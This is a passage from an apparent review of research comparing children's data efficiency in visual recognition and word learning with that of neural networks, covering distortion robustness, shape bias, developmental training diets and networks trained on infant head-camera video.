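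Some participants saw pictures with up to 35% of the pixels turned black or white, and others saw pictures warped by increasing amounts. The researchers gave five networks the same tests. VGG-19 and ResNeXt had been trained only on standard ImageNet, BiT-M on 14 million images, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion. When a network gave a narrower answer, such as "German shepherd", they counted it as "dog".

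Accuracy rose with age, with the largest increase between the 4-to-6 and 7-to-9 groups. The youngest children made more mistakes than adults even on clean pictures. But as noise increased, their accuracy fell by about the same proportion as adults' did, and with warping it fell by only slightly more. On the more heavily distorted pictures, the two ImageNet networks were 15% to 30% less robust than the youngest children. The networks with more training data did far better and sometimes beat adults. SWAG and the 13- to 15-year-olds both scored roughly 65%, within two percentage points of each other.

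The claim that the youngest children are nearly adult-like depends on dividing each group's score on distorted pictures by its score on clean ones. If an adult names 96% of clean pictures and 72% of distorted ones, while a child names 80% and 60%, both keep three quarters of their accuracy and count as equally robust, although the child gets fewer distorted pictures right. The measure makes no sense at the extreme, because someone who guesses every time scores 6.25% on both kinds of picture and counts as perfectly robust. Huber and colleagues raise this problem and report both scores.

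Dividing is the right correction if children do worse only because they haven't yet learned a few of the categories. The scores by category support that explanation. Four- to six-year-olds recognised aeroplanes almost as well as adults did, but only 36% of undistorted clocks, against 97% for adults. However, *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier research for the view that recognising objects amid clutter, noise or abstraction doesn't become adult-like until at least age ten. The two views are compatible, since the absolute scores in Bern kept rising after the age of six.

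Only three adults took part in each experiment, so the adult level is a rough estimate. To avoid frustrating the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. They did not remove photographs that networks had failed to recognise, so the comparison slightly favours people.

### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

Two learners can reach the same score in different ways. To find out what people and networks go by, Huber and colleagues gave a third group of participants pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Either answer counts as correct. The measure, called shape bias, is the share of these correct answers that follow the shape:

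shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias was 0.88 for four- to six-year-olds and no higher than 0.97 at any age. Even the networks with the most training data relied on shape less than people did.

The way these pictures are made may explain part of the gap. The texture covers the whole picture, including the background, so a network has to find the object before it can use the shape. *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers ?* used pictures with the texture on the object alone, and tested whether a network's internal description of a picture was closer to that of a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. On common objects, the best networks came close to toddlers. On unfamiliar shapes, SWSL did better than three-year-olds, but only after a crude correction that multiplied every network's score by 1.33. The correction was made because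 an untrained network had also scored lower on those shapes. The toddlers' scores came from earlier studies with different pictures, so this comparison is also approximate.

Huber and colleagues also checked whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree (both right or both wrong) on 82% of pictures by luck alone, so the researchers used a statistic that removes chance agreement:

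κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two observers agreed on 91% of pictures, κ would be 0.5. On distorted pictures, κ averaged 0.36 between people from different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks. Young children and adults tend to misidentify the same pictures, while networks mostly misidentify others. The networks didn't agree much with one another either, with an average κ of at most 0.18. These averages pool networks trained on about a million images with one trained on billions, so networks trained on more images may err more like people than 0.13 suggests.

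SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, matched teenagers' accuracy on these distortions but did not share their preference for shape. This matters for data efficiency because an equal score doesn't imply that a network has learned the same thing as a child.

### Outlines, silhouettes and younger children

Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, showed 128 children aged three to five the outline of an object for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a masking pattern before and after, and asked which of two objects it was. A third of the children saw complete outlines, a third saw disturbed ones and a third saw outlines with pieces missing. Four- and five-year-olds did better than chance with all three kinds of outline at every duration. Three-year-olds did so at every duration with complete outlines, but only at 200 milliseconds with disturbed ones and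 at 250 with pieces missing.

The networks had to make the same two-way choices. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each network's internal descriptions of ordinary photographs, such as aeroplanes and cars, then tested it on the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier, with 5 to 300 photographs, and kept the best result, which favoured the networks. Even so, the networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only at the fastest speeds or in the hardest conditions. They rarely matched four- or five-year-olds.

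The full study, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (Ayzenberg, Sener and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2025), covers a wider range of networks. Some reached the children's level, but only if they had "received more object examples than children are capable of experiencing". In Temple University's *New research reveals superior visual perception in humans compared with AI* (2025), Ayzenberg concluded that human vision is "far more data efficient than current AI".

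The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as an example. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. One network in the 2024 test had trained on 14 million photographs. To see that many different objects, the child would need to see a new one every four waking seconds. Even matching the 1.5 million photographs in the smallest training set would require a new object every 38 seconds, which is unlikely given how few objects appear in head-camera recordings. So some networks that did worse than the children had probably seen more different objects than any child could. But if every glance at the same cup counts as an example, the four-year-old has had more examples than either training set contains.

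Toddlers can't sort pictures into 16 categories, so researchers at Indiana University built an easier task called ModelVsBaby, described in *Learning from infant perspective*. The child hears a name and picks the matching item from a few alternatives. The test uses eight familiar categories in five versions: photographs, silhouettes, blurred pictures, figures built from simple solids, and isolated patches of detail. Children identified silhouettes about as well as photographs, and did worse on the other three. Larger networks generally scored higher, but their results also varied a lot with the kind of picture.

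*Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers ?* reuses some of these pictures to compare a wider set of networks on the simplified figures. Several reached the estimated level of two-year-olds, including some trained without labels or text. The networks that were best at recognising ordinary pictures also tended to be best at recognising the simplified figures.

The networks did worse on a harder test, in which researchers flipped the top half of animal silhouettes from left to right, so that each animal's head ended up over its hind legs. This disrupts recognition in adults but hardly changed the networks' results. Toddlers haven't taken this test, and sensitivity to how parts are arranged matures only in later childhood, so the result doesn't yet show that toddlers outperform the networks.

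### From test scores to data efficiency

The fact that children outperformed the ImageNet networks is limited evidence of data efficiency, because they may have done so partly by seeing more images. By Huber and colleagues' preferred estimate, a five-year-old has seen 8 to 66 times as many images as standard ImageNet contains. Networks that matched people after far more input provide better evidence, but their developers weren't looking for the smallest sufficient training set. BiT-M matched SWSL with a small fraction of the images, so that level of robustness doesn't require hundreds of millions of different images.

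The Bern comparison also did not vary the amount of data on its own. Its networks differ in design, number of parameters, number of passes through the training images, and whether people or hashtags supplied the labels. Design alone can make a difference. Huber and colleagues note that vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes a picture as a set of patches, are more robust than standard networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. In Ayzenberg and Lourenco's 2024 test, a network with feedback connections, trained on 1.5 million images, matched or outperformed a larger one trained on 14 million.

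The number of categories also complicates the comparison. ImageNet networks are trained partly to tell dog breeds apart, which a 16-category test doesn't measure. A network trained on only those 16 categories might need fewer images. But children, too, have learned far more than the 16 categories, including much that has nothing to do with naming pictures. The test photographs also came from ImageNet, so they resembled the networks' training images but were unusual for a five-year-old to see.

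Another possibility is that children have had more practice with poor images. They see things in dim light, half hidden or out of the corner of the eye, while the photographs in a training set are mostly clear. This could explain some of their robustness, but hardly their performance on images with randomly blackened pixels, which they seldom see in everyday life. Raj, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, cite earlier work in which training on distorted images didn't prepare networks for new kinds of distortion either, though it made them robust to the kinds they had trained on.

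Huber and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the training data. They suggest that with better data, even existing network designs might become robust with as little data as people need. Several groups have since tried to improve the data by changing how the pictures look during training.

### Pictures that sharpen as training goes on

A newborn's sight is very blurry, with weak colour and little sensitivity to contrast, and it improves over months and years. Networks normally train on sharp, full-colour photographs from the start. If early blur and weak colour lead a learner to rely on overall shape, because fine texture isn't visible yet, a child's robustness might come from the order of the input rather than a better way of learning.

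Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision*, tested this with measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. They assigned each stage of training an age and degraded every photograph to match it, in three ways:

- They blurred it according to the sharpness of sight at that age.
- They split it into its spatial frequencies (coarse and fine patterns of light and dark) and deleted those too faint to see at that age.
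- They mixed it with a grey version of itself, using less grey as the age increased.

Control networks had the same design and trained on the same photographs for 300 epochs, but the photographs were sharp throughout. All the final tests used undegraded pictures unless the test called for distortion. The main training set was ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Lu and colleagues compared three settings of the diet.

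| Training on ecoset | Shape bias | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures throughout | 0.34 | 63.0% |
| Diet, set to favour accuracy | 0.70 | 65.0% |
| Diet, balanced | 0.83 | 58.7% |
| Diet, set to favour shape | 0.90 | — |

The last network's shape preference was about as strong as that of Huber and colleagues' youngest children, who scored 0.88, and it reached this level without extra images. With only 280,000 photographs, the same setting gave 0.94. Over 300 epochs, that is 84 million presentations, almost exactly the top of the preferred range for a five-year-old. The preference also appeared early, with the balanced network reaching 0.87 at a simulated age of about 20 months. By then it had trained for ten epochs, or at most 15 million presentations, fewer than one for each second that a real child of that age has been awake.

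Contrast mattered much more than blur, the focus of most earlier work along these lines. Training with only the contrast changes gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone and 0.44 for blur and colour together.

The balanced network was also more robust to image distortion. At high levels, it was about twice as accurate as the control on images with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images with defects such as heavy compression. Lu and colleagues compared it with people only on blurred objects and faces, where its accuracy fell roughly as people's does. For the other distortions, they showed that the diet works better than ordinary training, but didn't show whether it brings the network to a child's level.

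The shape result warrants some caution. Lu and colleagues tried a range of settings and picked one because it scored highly on shape, and across the settings accuracy tended to fall as shape preference rose. Shape bias also excludes pictures for which a network gives neither the shape nor the texture answer, so a network can score 0.90 while getting many pictures wrong. But the same settings worked on three training sets, and the balanced setting raised shape bias in eight other network designs, so the effect isn't limited to one network. The networks still had a human label for every photograph, far more naming than a child gets.

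In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the labels from this part of the training. Their method, CATDiet, gradually makes the pictures sharper and more colourful, and trains the network to give similar descriptions to neighbouring video frames. They first used videos circling about 4,500 objects in ten categories, taking ten frames from each. They then measured errors on corrupted pictures relative to a reference, so lower scores are better. With the colour changes alone, the natural order from grey to colour scored 84.8, shuffling the same stages scored 87.3, full colour throughout scored 90.8, and going from colour to grey scored 94.1. The complete method scored 72.0. The shuffled version is the most informative control because that network received the same mixture of pictures as the one trained in the natural order and still did slightly worse.

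Cai and colleagues then trained models on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child, using the diet for the first 30% of training and ordinary training after that. They tried two self-supervised methods, DINO and SimCLR, each with a convolutional network and a transformer. SimCLR also makes the descriptions of altered copies of a picture more alike, while making those of different pictures less alike.

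| Network | Error on corrupted ImageNet pictures, ordinary training | With the diet | Shape score, ordinary training | With the diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, transformer | 77.0 | 71.5 | 19.8% | 29.1% |
| SimCLR, convolutional | 71.3 | 64.8 | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| DINO, transformer | 70.2 | 70.3 | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| DINO, convolutional | 77.4 | 66.7 | 19.3% | 24.0% |

Three of the four networks became more robust, and the fourth didn't change. Cai and colleagues call the resulting shape preferences "human-like", but scores of 19% to 45% don't seem to support that description. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 88% in Bern, because Cai and colleagues divide by a larger set of pictures, including some that only a rival network identified by shape or texture. Even so, the gains over ordinary training are small and come from just three categories. One network got worse at recognising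 silhouettes, scoring 41% with the diet and 54% without it.

Raj and colleagues tested blur alone. They blurred all the pictures for the first fifth of training, then kept some blurred pictures in the mix because the networks otherwise forgot what they had learned from them. Errors on corrupted pictures fell by up to 8.3% on a set of very small images and 4.4% on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, while accuracy on clean pictures dropped slightly. These modest gains are consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that blur is the less important part of the training diet.

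So a network can acquire a child's preference for shape without more images, and it can become considerably more robust, though neither Lu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues showed that it matches children across distortions. This weakens the inference from "children are more robust" to "children have a better way of learning", because presenting the same photographs to a network in a different form removes part of the difference. Children are still data-efficient. A network trained on the diet learns more from each photograph, and if infants benefit in the same way, they learn more from each glance because of their immature eyes, which they are born with and which require no extra data.

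### How newer models score

By 2021, the best networks had largely caught up with adults in accuracy at recognising distorted photographs of common objects. Large general-purpose models have done worse on some other tests of shape. Lu and colleagues used pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as the buildings of a village, together form the outline of a cat or a teapot. GPT-4o recognised the hidden shape in 15% of the pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21%. A small network trained on the visual diet recognised it in 36%, compared with 9% for the same design with ordinary training.

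*BabyVision* (2026) tested newer models differently, using 388 visual puzzles of the sort that children aged 3 to 12 can solve with little or no language. The puzzles involve telling similar figures apart, following a line, judging spatial relations and spotting simple patterns. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7, below six-year-olds and far below the adult average of 94.1, according to the paper's abstract. Image generators, which answer by drawing, also had trouble. The Decoder reported that one of them, Nano Banana Pro, scored 35.4% on tasks such as finding differences, and that every generator failed completely at mazes and at connecting lines.

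Those scores date from January 2026, and later models may well do better. The puzzles test reasoning about pictures more than recognising what is in them, so a model could fail at a maze and still name the objects in a noisy photograph as well as a teenager can.

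## Networks trained on children's own recordings

The tests in the previous section compared children who had grown up in homes and streets with networks trained mostly on web photographs. Training a network on video from a child's head camera removes most of that difference in experience. Any remaining gap in test performance must come from the amount of video, what the camera fails to record, or how the network learns.

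Success in such an experiment is easier to interpret than failure. If a network learns to tell cups from shoes, the video contained enough information to learn the difference, and a learner needs no more inborn knowledge than the network had. A failure could result from any of those three causes.

### What one child's video can teach

In 2020, Orhan and colleagues trained networks without labels on SAYCam, a set of recordings from three children. *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues, 2023) reports that this training pushed the networks to represent frames similarly if they were close together in time and differently if they were far apart. Orhan and colleagues concluded that a generic method could learn powerful visual representations from a child's view.

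Orhan and Lake later used newer methods to train a separate network for each child, without labels, on 137 to 194 hours of video sampled at five frames a second. To see what each network had learned, they froze it and tested its internal descriptions on nine tasks, such as naming objects, recognising places and outlining objects. For most tasks, they trained one simple layer on top of the frozen network, using labels. The table gives each network's average score relative to that of a network of the same design trained without labels on all of ImageNet.

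| Training data | Average score relative to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1.28 million photographs | 100% |
| 200 hours of short YouTube clips | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| ImageNet, a random tenth | 69.7% |
| Child A, 141 hours | 66.5% |
| 200 hours of adults' head-camera video | 65.6% |
| Child Y, 137 hours | 64.5% |
| No training | 18.6% |

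The often-quoted 70% slightly overstates how much a network learns from child S's video, because an untrained network already gets 18.6%. Measured from that baseline, training on the video gave 63% of the improvement that training on ImageNet gave.

The network still learned a lot from under three weeks of waking life. But it learned just as much from a tenth of ImageNet, or 128,000 photographs, as from the 3.5 million frames in child S's video. At one fixation per photograph, a person could look through that tenth in 14 hours. So networks trained with these methods learn much less from an hour of a child's view than from the photographs a person could look through in an hour. Some of the tasks used photographs like ImageNet's, which favours ImageNet, but the difference is large. If children learn well from such repetitive material, they learn in some way that these networks don't.

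Networks trained on adults' recordings did about as well as those trained on children's, and networks trained on YouTube clips did slightly better. Orhan and Lake point out that these broad averages could hide finer differences.

The networks' main weakness was separating objects from their surroundings. They relied more on the background than the network trained on all of ImageNet did. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had the same problem, so Orhan and Lake think a learner may need to see objects against many backgrounds. They also trained networks to fill in the bottom half of a picture from the top half. The network trained on child S's recordings usually continued an object's colour, texture and rough outline correctly, but it couldn't produce plausible legs for a dog. Orhan and Lake conclude that an inborn ability to pick out objects may be unnecessary for basic recognition,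 but leave open whether human-level recognition requires it.

All these networks learned from single frames. *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective* (2024) reports that networks trained on video from one child learned more accurate and more robust descriptions of objects than networks trained on still frames from the same video. The video-trained networks could also learn to recognise actions from a few labelled examples. The earlier results were therefore weaker partly because single frames leave out motion.

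### Training in the order of a childhood

A child's view changes as the child learns to sit, crawl and walk, and the order of these changes might act as a curriculum. Sheybani and colleagues tested this idea with about 40 hours of head-camera video from each of three age groups (2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months). They trained a network to fill in hidden parts of short clips, in three stages of about 13 hours of video each. One version trained on the age groups from youngest to oldest, and another from oldest to youngest. Others trained on a random mixture or started with adults' video.

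The natural order gave the best results on all three tests, which involved recognising actions in YouTube clips, simple actions with everyday objects, and how a toy was moving. The reverse order gave the worst, although that network had trained on data from the same three age groups.

The youngest infants' video seems to be good to start training on because it is simple and changes slowly. When Sheybani and colleagues used only frames with similar amounts of edge detail from each group, or used still frames instead of clips, the gap between the two orders shrank. The gap was also smaller with two other training methods, and it shrank as training went on. Starting with a baby's view may therefore speed up a network's early learning without changing its final performance much. A good start could matter more for a child, who can't repeat the first three months.

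Starting with simpler input also helps when the simplicity comes from the eye rather than the scene. Cai and colleagues trained networks on infants' head-camera video with images that gradually sharpened, which improved depth perception as well as object recognition.

### Predicting one frame from another

The most impressive results so far come from the Zero-shot World Model, which Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. The model learns only to predict one video frame from another. It performs other tasks "zero-shot", meaning without training on examples of them.

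Each training example is a pair of frames, 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. The computer divides each frame into 1,024 small squares. The network gets the whole of the first frame, f₁, and a random 10% of the squares of the second, f₂. It then predicts all of f₂, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared error in the pixels:

prediction = Ψ(f₁, 10% of f₂)

error = ‖f₂ − prediction‖²

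Suppose a hand is pushing a red cup. The first frame shows what the cup looks like. The hundred or so visible squares of the second frame show too little to redraw the cup, but enough to tell that it has moved left. To predict well, the network must take appearance from the first frame and movement from the second. As a result, a change to a few squares is enough to signal movement to the trained network.

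Aw and colleagues use this to question the network. They change its input slightly, run it again and compare the two predictions.

- To find out where a point went, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame. The two predictions differ most at the place where the point ended up.
- For depth, they replace the two frames with two pictures taken at the same moment by side-by-side cameras, like a pair of eyes. Near points shift more between the pictures than distant ones.
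- To outline an object, they move one small piece of it and hold the corners of the picture still, so that the network doesn't take the change for a camera movement. Whatever the network predicts will move along with the piece belongs to the same object. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.
- For simple physics, they reveal where a hand has moved to, and the network predicts what happens to the things it touches.

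One network was trained on BabyView's 868 hours of recordings, which come from 34 children. On real videos, it followed points about as well as specialised networks trained with labels. It outlined objects about as well as several networks trained on a large labelled collection, though not as well as SAM 2, a Meta model that learned from far more human annotations. It was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away.

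These comparisons have limitations. CoTracker3, one of the specialised networks, normally follows a point through a whole video but got only two frames here. The World Model used two pictures to judge depth, while the depth networks it matched or beat used one. The one specialised depth network that also used two did better than the World Model. The depth test was also small, with 103 ordinary pictures and 61 upside-down ones.

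More surprisingly, a network trained on 132 hours of video from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months, did about as well on most tasks as one trained on all 868 hours. The 132 hours amount to about 12 days of waking life. The usual training run of 102 million frame pairs corresponds to about 950 hours of video, so the network went through the child's recordings about seven times. But a version that went through them only once, in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day, performed similarly. It apparently didn't forget the earlier material, as networks trained on one thing after another can.

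Measured by hours of video, a network can be about as data-efficient as an infant, at least for some abilities. Within their first few months, infants become sensitive to the differences between their two eyes' images that signal depth. In the 868-hour run, the network made 80% of its eventual progress on depth after 4.6% of training, or about 44 hours of video. It reached the same point after about 83 hours for hand-and-object physics, 165 for following points and 660 for outlining objects. Aw and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a developmental timetable, because the tests differ in difficulty. Newborns also see far less sharply than a camera, so 44 hours of a newborn's view would contain less visual detail.

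### What the World Model was given and what its tests leave out

The network's success depended on both the training task and how it was queried. When Aw and colleagues trained it with equal shares of both frames hidden, its performance fell sharply. When they kept the original training but replaced their queries with a standard comparison of internal representations, the network did only about as well as other self-supervised models. It beat DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 on motion and depth but fell behind DINOv3 on outlining objects.

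The researchers wrote those questions, but a baby has nobody to write them. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have supplied an equivalent in fixed brain circuits. On this account, a child learns from experience how the world moves but is born with ways of using that knowledge to find objects and judge distances. This would be much less inborn knowledge than a ready-made concept of an object, but it would still be some, so the 132 hours don't account for everything the system can do.

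The physics test is also easy. It has 100 pairs of pictures of a hand moving one or two objects on a table, and a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to what really happened than to the starting picture, so a blurry guess in roughly the right direction can pass. The World Model scored near 100% on almost every part, and so did the internet-trained V-JEPA 2. A model trained on BabyView with V-JEPA 2's method did not reach that level.

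Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) got very different results with a harder test, described in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*. The test uses pairs of videos, one of which shows something impossible, such as an object that vanishes while hidden. The network's prediction error serves as a measure of surprise, and the network passes if the error is larger for the impossible video. Psychologists test babies in a similar way, by measuring how long they look.

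| Network | Training video | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Internet video, by this paper's count 1.73 million hours | 52% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos, 128 hours | 54% |
| People | — | 96% |

Random guessing scores 50%. The network trained on over 3,000 times as much video did no better than the others, so a shortage of children's video can't fully explain the results. V-JEPA 2 scored near 100% on one physics test and near chance on a harder one, so whether a model "understands physics" depends heavily on how that is defined. Infants under one year old pass simple versions of the harder kind of test.

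The World Model hasn't been given that test. Aw and colleagues left out weight, and also hidden objects, which require memory over many frames when their network works with two. They had no matching data from children, so they used specialised networks as a stand-in for human performance. The largest omission for this comparison is naming. The World Model can outline a cup, but there is no sign that it can recognise another cup as the same kind of thing.

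### Learning words from one child's recordings

Early computer models of word learning mostly did not use real images. A researcher might give the program the words "look, a ball" with a list of the objects present, such as BALL and SHOE, so the program never had to find the ball in an image. *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020) is, by its own account, the first study to simulate infant word learning from raw egocentric video.

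The best-known result came four years later, when Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child and transcripts of what people said to the child. Vong and Lake (2025) review it in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. One part of the network, already trained only on that child's video, described video frames, and the other described utterances. Training made the description of a frame more similar to that of the words spoken at that moment, and less similar to those of other utterances. If people often say "ball" while balls are in view, the word's description becomes more like that of balls. Psychologists call learning words from such repeated pairings cross-situational learning.

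In the test, the network had to choose which of four frames from the child's own recordings matched a word. It was right 61.6% of the time over 22 categories. Guessing gives 25%, so the score can be corrected:

share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The network's score is what it would get by matching about 49% of the words correctly every time and choosing at random for the rest. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on an enormous number of captioned web pictures, scored 66.7% on the same frames, only slightly higher than the network trained on 61 hours of one child's recordings. The test partly explains the small gap. Categories such as "floor" and "hand" are ambiguous when floors and hands appear in so many frames, and the smaller network had the advantage of training on recordings from the same home. It did only modestly on 64 categories shown in unfamiliar pictures.

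To check whether the result depended on one child, Vong and Lake transcribed the SAYCam recordings by computer, which gave them 266,000 utterances, about seven times as many as before. The network scored 56.9% when trained on the original videos with computer transcripts, and 57.1% when trained on entirely different videos of the same child. Training on all of that child's recordings, 3.5 times the original data, raised the score only to 63.2%.

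They then trained one network per child and tested each on 41 categories from that child's own recordings. The best scores were 51%, 49% and 43%. All are well above chance, but after the correction they are equivalent to knowing roughly a quarter to a third of the words. The child with the lowest score often heard their parents talk to each other about things out of view.

### Forty-eight children and borrowed vision

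In October 2026, Frank and colleagues scaled this up to 2,441 hours of mostly English recordings from 48 BabyView children, with 1.69 million pairs of a video frame and an utterance. They also separated learning to see from learning which words go with which things, two problems the earlier work had combined.

To do this, they froze the part of the network that describes images and trained only the link to words. In one version, the frozen part was a DINOv3 network already trained on 1.7 billion web images. In the other, it was the same kind of network, trained from scratch on 9.7 million frames from the children's cameras. The test used photographs of 60 common objects on a white background, again with four choices.

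The network scored 81.6% with the web-trained vision. With vision learned from the children's video, it scored far lower at every amount of data, though still above chance and about the same as Vong and Lake's networks.

Networks trained on web images might have an unfair advantage on stock photographs, so Frank and colleagues made a second test from children's recordings that they hadn't used in the word training. The web-trained networks still did better. But both kinds of network could sort the clean test photographs into categories almost perfectly, so the child-trained ones seem to have failed at picking out the right object in a cluttered room while somebody was talking about it.

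The network learned mostly from the small share of utterances that refer to something visible. The best network's accuracy rose to 88.8% when it was trained on those alone. Removing them from the full set reduced accuracy drastically, while removing an equal number of other utterances, matched for length and for how common their nouns were, improved it slightly. This network and others like it need an external filter to select the useful examples. *BabyVLM-V2* used a separate matching network to filter SAYCam, which left 138 of 478 hours. A child has to work out what people are talking about without such a filter, though pointing and eye contact help.

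### How children's learning speeds up

Frank and colleagues also plotted the networks' progress against children's, scoring both on the same 40 words. They estimated the children's scores from thousands of vocabulary questionnaires filled in by parents, assuming that a child would choose correctly for a known word and guess otherwise. The full set of recordings is equivalent to the waking hours in a little over seven months of childhood.

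At twelve months, children know few of these words, although they have been awake for more hours than the network's recordings cover. Their knowledge grows very quickly through the second year. The networks start learning from even a small amount of data, but improve much more gradually as the data increases.

Whether a child or a network learns more from each hour depends on the child's age. On these words, the network with web-trained vision beats a one-year-old after less input from children's lives, but the comparison looks much better for the child a year later. The child's increasing gains per hour are the opposite of the diminishing returns that are usual in machine learning.

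The network's head start is somewhat misleading, because it began with vision trained on 1.7 billion photographs. A baby may spend much of the first year developing comparable vision, then learn words quickly. Frank and colleagues list this as one possible explanation, along with improvements in memory, attention and the ability to tell what other people mean. Babies may also understand words before their parents notice. The network went through its data 20 times in random order, so its curve shows how performance changes with the amount of data, not how one learner develops.

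Results were similar on a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12. The best network scored only 48%, again with four choices, partly because 17 of the 159 words never came up in the recordings. Children's scores rose much more steeply with experience than the networks' did.

### Near chance without outside help

Lin and colleagues set a stricter rule in their EgoBabyVLM challenge of May 2026. The network must learn everything, including vision and language, from 863 hours of BabyView. They trained two types of network this way, CLIP+, which learns to match pictures with words, and LLaVA, which learns to write captions. They then trained the same designs on similar amounts of other material. Their test has about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, and random guessing would score 50%.

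| Training material | CLIP+ | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Larger models trained on web data scored 79% to 93%. Training the BabyView networks on words and pictures together did little to improve their vision or language separately, and often made these abilities worse.

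Lin and colleagues blame the loose match between what people say and what the camera shows. To test this, they gave some of the photographs the wrong captions. CLIP+ scored 65.9% with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all of them.

This confirms that some captions must match their images, but CLIP+ can learn even when most don't. With three quarters of the captions shuffled, it still did much better than when trained on BabyView, where perhaps 10 to 16% of utterances refer to something in view. Alignment that low might be enough to explain the difference, but cluttered frames, poor vision and shorter utterances (five words on average, against ten in the captions) could also contribute.

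The word-learning results fit together better once they are corrected for guessing.

| Network | Source of its vision | Test | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues, 2024 | One child's video | 22 categories, same child's home | 61.6% | 49% |
| Vong and Lake | One child's video | 41 categories, same child's home | 43 to 51% | 24 to 35% |
| Frank and colleagues | 1.7 billion web images | 60 categories, new photographs | 81.6% | 75% |
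| Lin and colleagues, CLIP+ | BabyView | Nouns and adjectives, new pictures | 53.4% | 7% |

The last test is the hardest because it deliberately includes rare words and uses cartoons as well as realistic pictures. A network can learn some common words in a familiar home from a child's video alone, but so far it needs better vision to apply many of them to new pictures.

### Why scenes are easier than names

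The World Model learned a lot about motion and depth from these recordings, while other networks learned very little about words from them. One reason is that the recordings contain far more examples for predicting frames than for learning words. An hour of video has 108,000 frames, and each one is a correct answer for a network that predicts frames. Even by the higher estimate, the same hour has only about 110 utterances that refer to something in view. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the real difference is smaller than a thousandfold, but still very large.

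The other reason is variety. Things move the same way in every home, so a network can learn about motion from just one. But objects in a category such as "chair" can look quite different from each other, and one home has only a few of them. This would explain why the World Model did nearly as well when trained on 132 hours from one child as on 868 hours from 34 children. This explanation fits less well with Orhan and Lake's finding that adding recordings from two more children barely improved object recognition, though three homes are still very few.

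The training method matters too. All of the vision networks that Frank and colleagues tested used DINOv3. On BabyView, Aw and colleagues got much better results for motion with their own method than with DINOv3. So the weak word learning may be due as much to DINOv3 as to children's video. The obvious next experiment is to teach words to a network that has first learned to pick out objects as the World Model does. Aw and colleagues list combining their model with language as future work.

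### How much the missing experience matters

Every recording in these experiments covers a small part of a childhood. Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic amount would be roughly a hundred times all of SAYCam. Their networks also had no sound, touch or sense of their own movement, and couldn't choose where to look. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move. BabyView's cameras record head movements, so researchers could test part of this idea.

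The image quality is also poor. SAYCam's frames measure 640 by 480 pixels and often have motion blur, and researchers usually shrink them further. A child sees whatever they look at in fine detail, but a small toy across the room may cover only a few pixels of a frame.

Some of the differences favour the networks. Orhan and Lake note that their networks learned by a procedure the brain probably can't use, and that cropping and recolouring the frames provided extra training examples. These advantages could make a child's video look more informative than it would be to a brain.

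The missing experience is a good reason to discount the networks' failures, but not their successes, since the World Model learned what it did without touch or action. The poor word scores are weak evidence that networks learn less than children from the same input. Lin and colleagues describe everyday video as "the very regime in which humans thrive", but 863 hours is about eleven weeks of waking life, which is too little for a child to pass their test.

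A shortage of video is a less convincing explanation for the networks' weak vision. BabyView now has 2,701 hours of recordings from 51 children, about a third of the time a two-year-old has been awake. A child that age recognises some 300 kinds of object, even in clutter and from odd angles, after seeing far fewer homes than appear in the recordings. Unless networks improve sharply with the next few thousand hours, too little video won't be enough to explain the gap between them and children.

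## Extrapolating to a whole childhood of video

BabyView covers only about eight months of waking life, so any estimate of what a network would learn from five years of a child's video has to be an extrapolation. The usual method is to train copies of a network on growing amounts of video, test each one, and plot its accuracy against the logarithm of the hours. If the points lie roughly on a straight line, then:

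accuracy = a + b × log10(hours)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained each time the amount of video grows tenfold. The point where the line reaches human accuracy shows how much video is needed. Emin Orhan has made this estimate twice for object recognition, getting between a million and a billion years of video in 2021 and a little over two years in 2023.

### The human score to match

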